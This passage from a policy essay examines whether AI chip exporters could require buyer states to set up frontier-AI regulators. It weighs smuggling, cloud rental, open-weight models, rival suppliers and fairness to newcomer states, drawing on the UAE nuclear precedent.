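The first batch of 35,000 GB300s may already be enough to train a large model. If each chip performs about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and training achieves 40% of that, the batch would reach 10²⁶ operations, the Californian and Korean threshold, in about 33 days. A seller that wanted the regulator in place before the buyer could cross that threshold would have to ask for it before approving the batch.

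Cutting off later batches of chips would take effect slowly. Belfield points out that chips are hard to stockpile because new generations soon make them obsolete. He expects the largest training run in 2030 to be about 10,000 times the size of the run for GPT-4, which was released in 2023. That is growth of about 3.7-fold a year. On that trend, a cluster that could match the largest run in one month would need almost four months to match the largest run a year later, and about 14 months to match the largest run two years later. Within two years, a state without new chips would be unable to keep up with the frontier. It could still repeat its first-year run, and it would keep every model it had trained.

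Sellers could act faster if chips needed regular permission to run. Belfield describes a design in which a chip slows down or stops unless it receives a signed certificate from another party. A buyer might reasonably refuse to run AI services for its hospitals and ministries on chips that a foreign government could switch off. O'Keefe notes that nobody yet knows how well such mechanisms would withstand a well-resourced opponent.

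A state that cannot buy chips can rent them abroad. This is one of the easier gaps to close because a few mostly American companies own the largest clouds. Trager and colleagues propose licensing data centre operators, which would require those companies to turn away unlicensed developers, and O'Keefe would extend export controls to large amounts of cloud computing. Closing the gap requires clear legal authority, which American officials may not yet have for computing that a foreign customer uses over the internet.

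Smuggling bypasses the controls altogether. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an American case against a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At roughly $30,000 each, that would be about 5,300 chips. If they were all H100s and went to one buyer, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would have taken about a year and a half. Smuggling on that scale can supply many smaller projects but would hardly support a national programme at the frontier. However, prosecutors only know about the networks they catch, so the total could be larger.

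More efficient training is a greater threat to chip suppliers' leverage. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, points to R1, an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek worked under American export restrictions and claimed that R1 rivaled the leading proprietary systems at a fraction of their cost. R1 suggests that a condition on the newest chips will cover fewer capable models over time, although it does not prove that chips no longer matter, because DeepSeek had a large stock of Nvidia chips.

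Open-weight models further weaken chip suppliers' influence, since a state that downloads one needs no chips to train it. Gomes argues that strict controls without a supervised alternative push users towards smuggled chips, foreign providers and models running where nobody can monitor them. He reports that the platform Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025. But a government that wants millions of citizens to use a large model every day still needs many chips to run it. Chip suppliers therefore keep some influence over public services even after losing it over private users.

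Rival suppliers weakened the reactor sellers more than anything else did, but so far they matter less in chips. Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips, has looked for customers in the Gulf, but it has had far fewer and less capable chips to offer than Nvidia. That could change, and tough conditions on sales might speed the change by sending buyers to Huawei. The Carnegie Endowment warns that too much control would cut American technology companies off from major foreign markets. If the only condition were that a buyer have a regulator, most buyers would probably find meeting it easier than switching suppliers.

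Conditions on chip exports do not reach the countries where most frontier models come from. OpenAI and Anthropic buy American chips in America, without going through a foreign seller. The US government could make a regulator's approval a condition of holding large numbers of chips at home, as Belfield suggests, but it would need a regulator first. In theory, the allies that make the chips and the machines used to produce them could put conditions on the United States. Belfield considers a related possibility, that these allies might withhold supplies from an American project that shut them out. He doubts the threat is credible because Taiwan, Japan and South Korea rely on American military protection against China.

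The United States already withholds its best chips from Chinese developers for strategic reasons, so it has little left to withhold if China's rules fall short. Belfield thinks his agreement would at least give China a way to earn back some access.

Chip suppliers therefore have the most leverage over a wealthy state that is starting an AI programme, has few chips of its own and wants to train models close to the frontier. The UAE fit this description better in 2023 than after several large deliveries of chips.

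### Whether conditions would only protect the leaders

Newcomers have good reason to distrust such conditions, because the states that would set them already lead in AI and each delay for a newcomer keeps those states ahead. Belfield accepts that critics could attack his agreement, as they have the Non-Proliferation Treaty, for dividing states into those allowed to have a dangerous technology and those that are not. He thinks the UAE and Saudi Arabia, which import many chips but have no effective regulator for frontier AI, could resent it.

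The gap is already wide. Gomes cites a study by Lehdonvirta and colleagues that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered AI chips. According to figures he cites from the research group Epoch AI, the United States has about three quarters of the world's AI cluster performance and China about 15%. He argues that open-weight models are one of the few ways for most other countries to have AI they control, and that restricting these models would make those countries more dependent. The CNAS recommendation supports the suspicion, since its stated purpose includes keeping the American lead.

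Supporters reply that access could be the reward. O'Keefe proposes a formal commitment that would require the countries that gain most from frontier AI to share the benefits. A poorer member might choose cheap access to models, help in adapting them, reserved computing capacity, training for its officials, or cash. He wants the recipients to lead in deciding what counts as a fair offer, and he accepts that many in poorer countries think the IAEA's benefit-sharing programmes have fallen short.

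O'Keefe warns that generous terms could let a state collect chips and model parameters and then leave the agreement. Ongoing services, such as reserved computing in someone else's data centre, avoid much of that problem because they stop when the agreement does, while a state would keep any parameters it had copied. But services leave the newcomer dependent on a foreign provider, which Gomes and Al Bannai want to avoid. A newcomer is therefore likely to want chips, while a seller worried about defection is likely to offer services.

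States would find the condition easier to accept if they had help meeting it. Trager and colleagues would let the International AI Organization monitor firms directly for any state that asked, while the state kept the power to punish them. They compare this to aviation, where auditors found a serious safety problem in Kyrgyzstan in 2016 and experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States then helped resolve it. A small state could qualify for chips without hiring a hundred specialists, but it would rely on the organization for most of its regulator's work and would still need a few people able to understand the reports and act on them.

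A rich newcomer could easily afford a regulator. Britain's AI Security Institute costs about £66 million a year, while 35,000 advanced chips cost more than $1 billion. The UAE gave up far more in 2009, when it renounced enrichment to get reactors and American cooperation. It also secured the right to ask for renegotiation if the United States later gave another non-nuclear state in the Middle East better terms. A similar clause in chip agreements would answer part of the newcomers' objection, because a buyer required to have a regulator could ask for new terms if the seller waived that requirement for someone else.

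A government that has to spend several years building a regulator before it can buy chips would also want to know that the seller's offer will still be open when it finishes. The UAE's nuclear agreement runs for 30 years, but the American rule that sorted countries into chip tiers lasted four months. In June 2026 the Commerce Department cut off foreign users of two Anthropic models for 18 days without warning.
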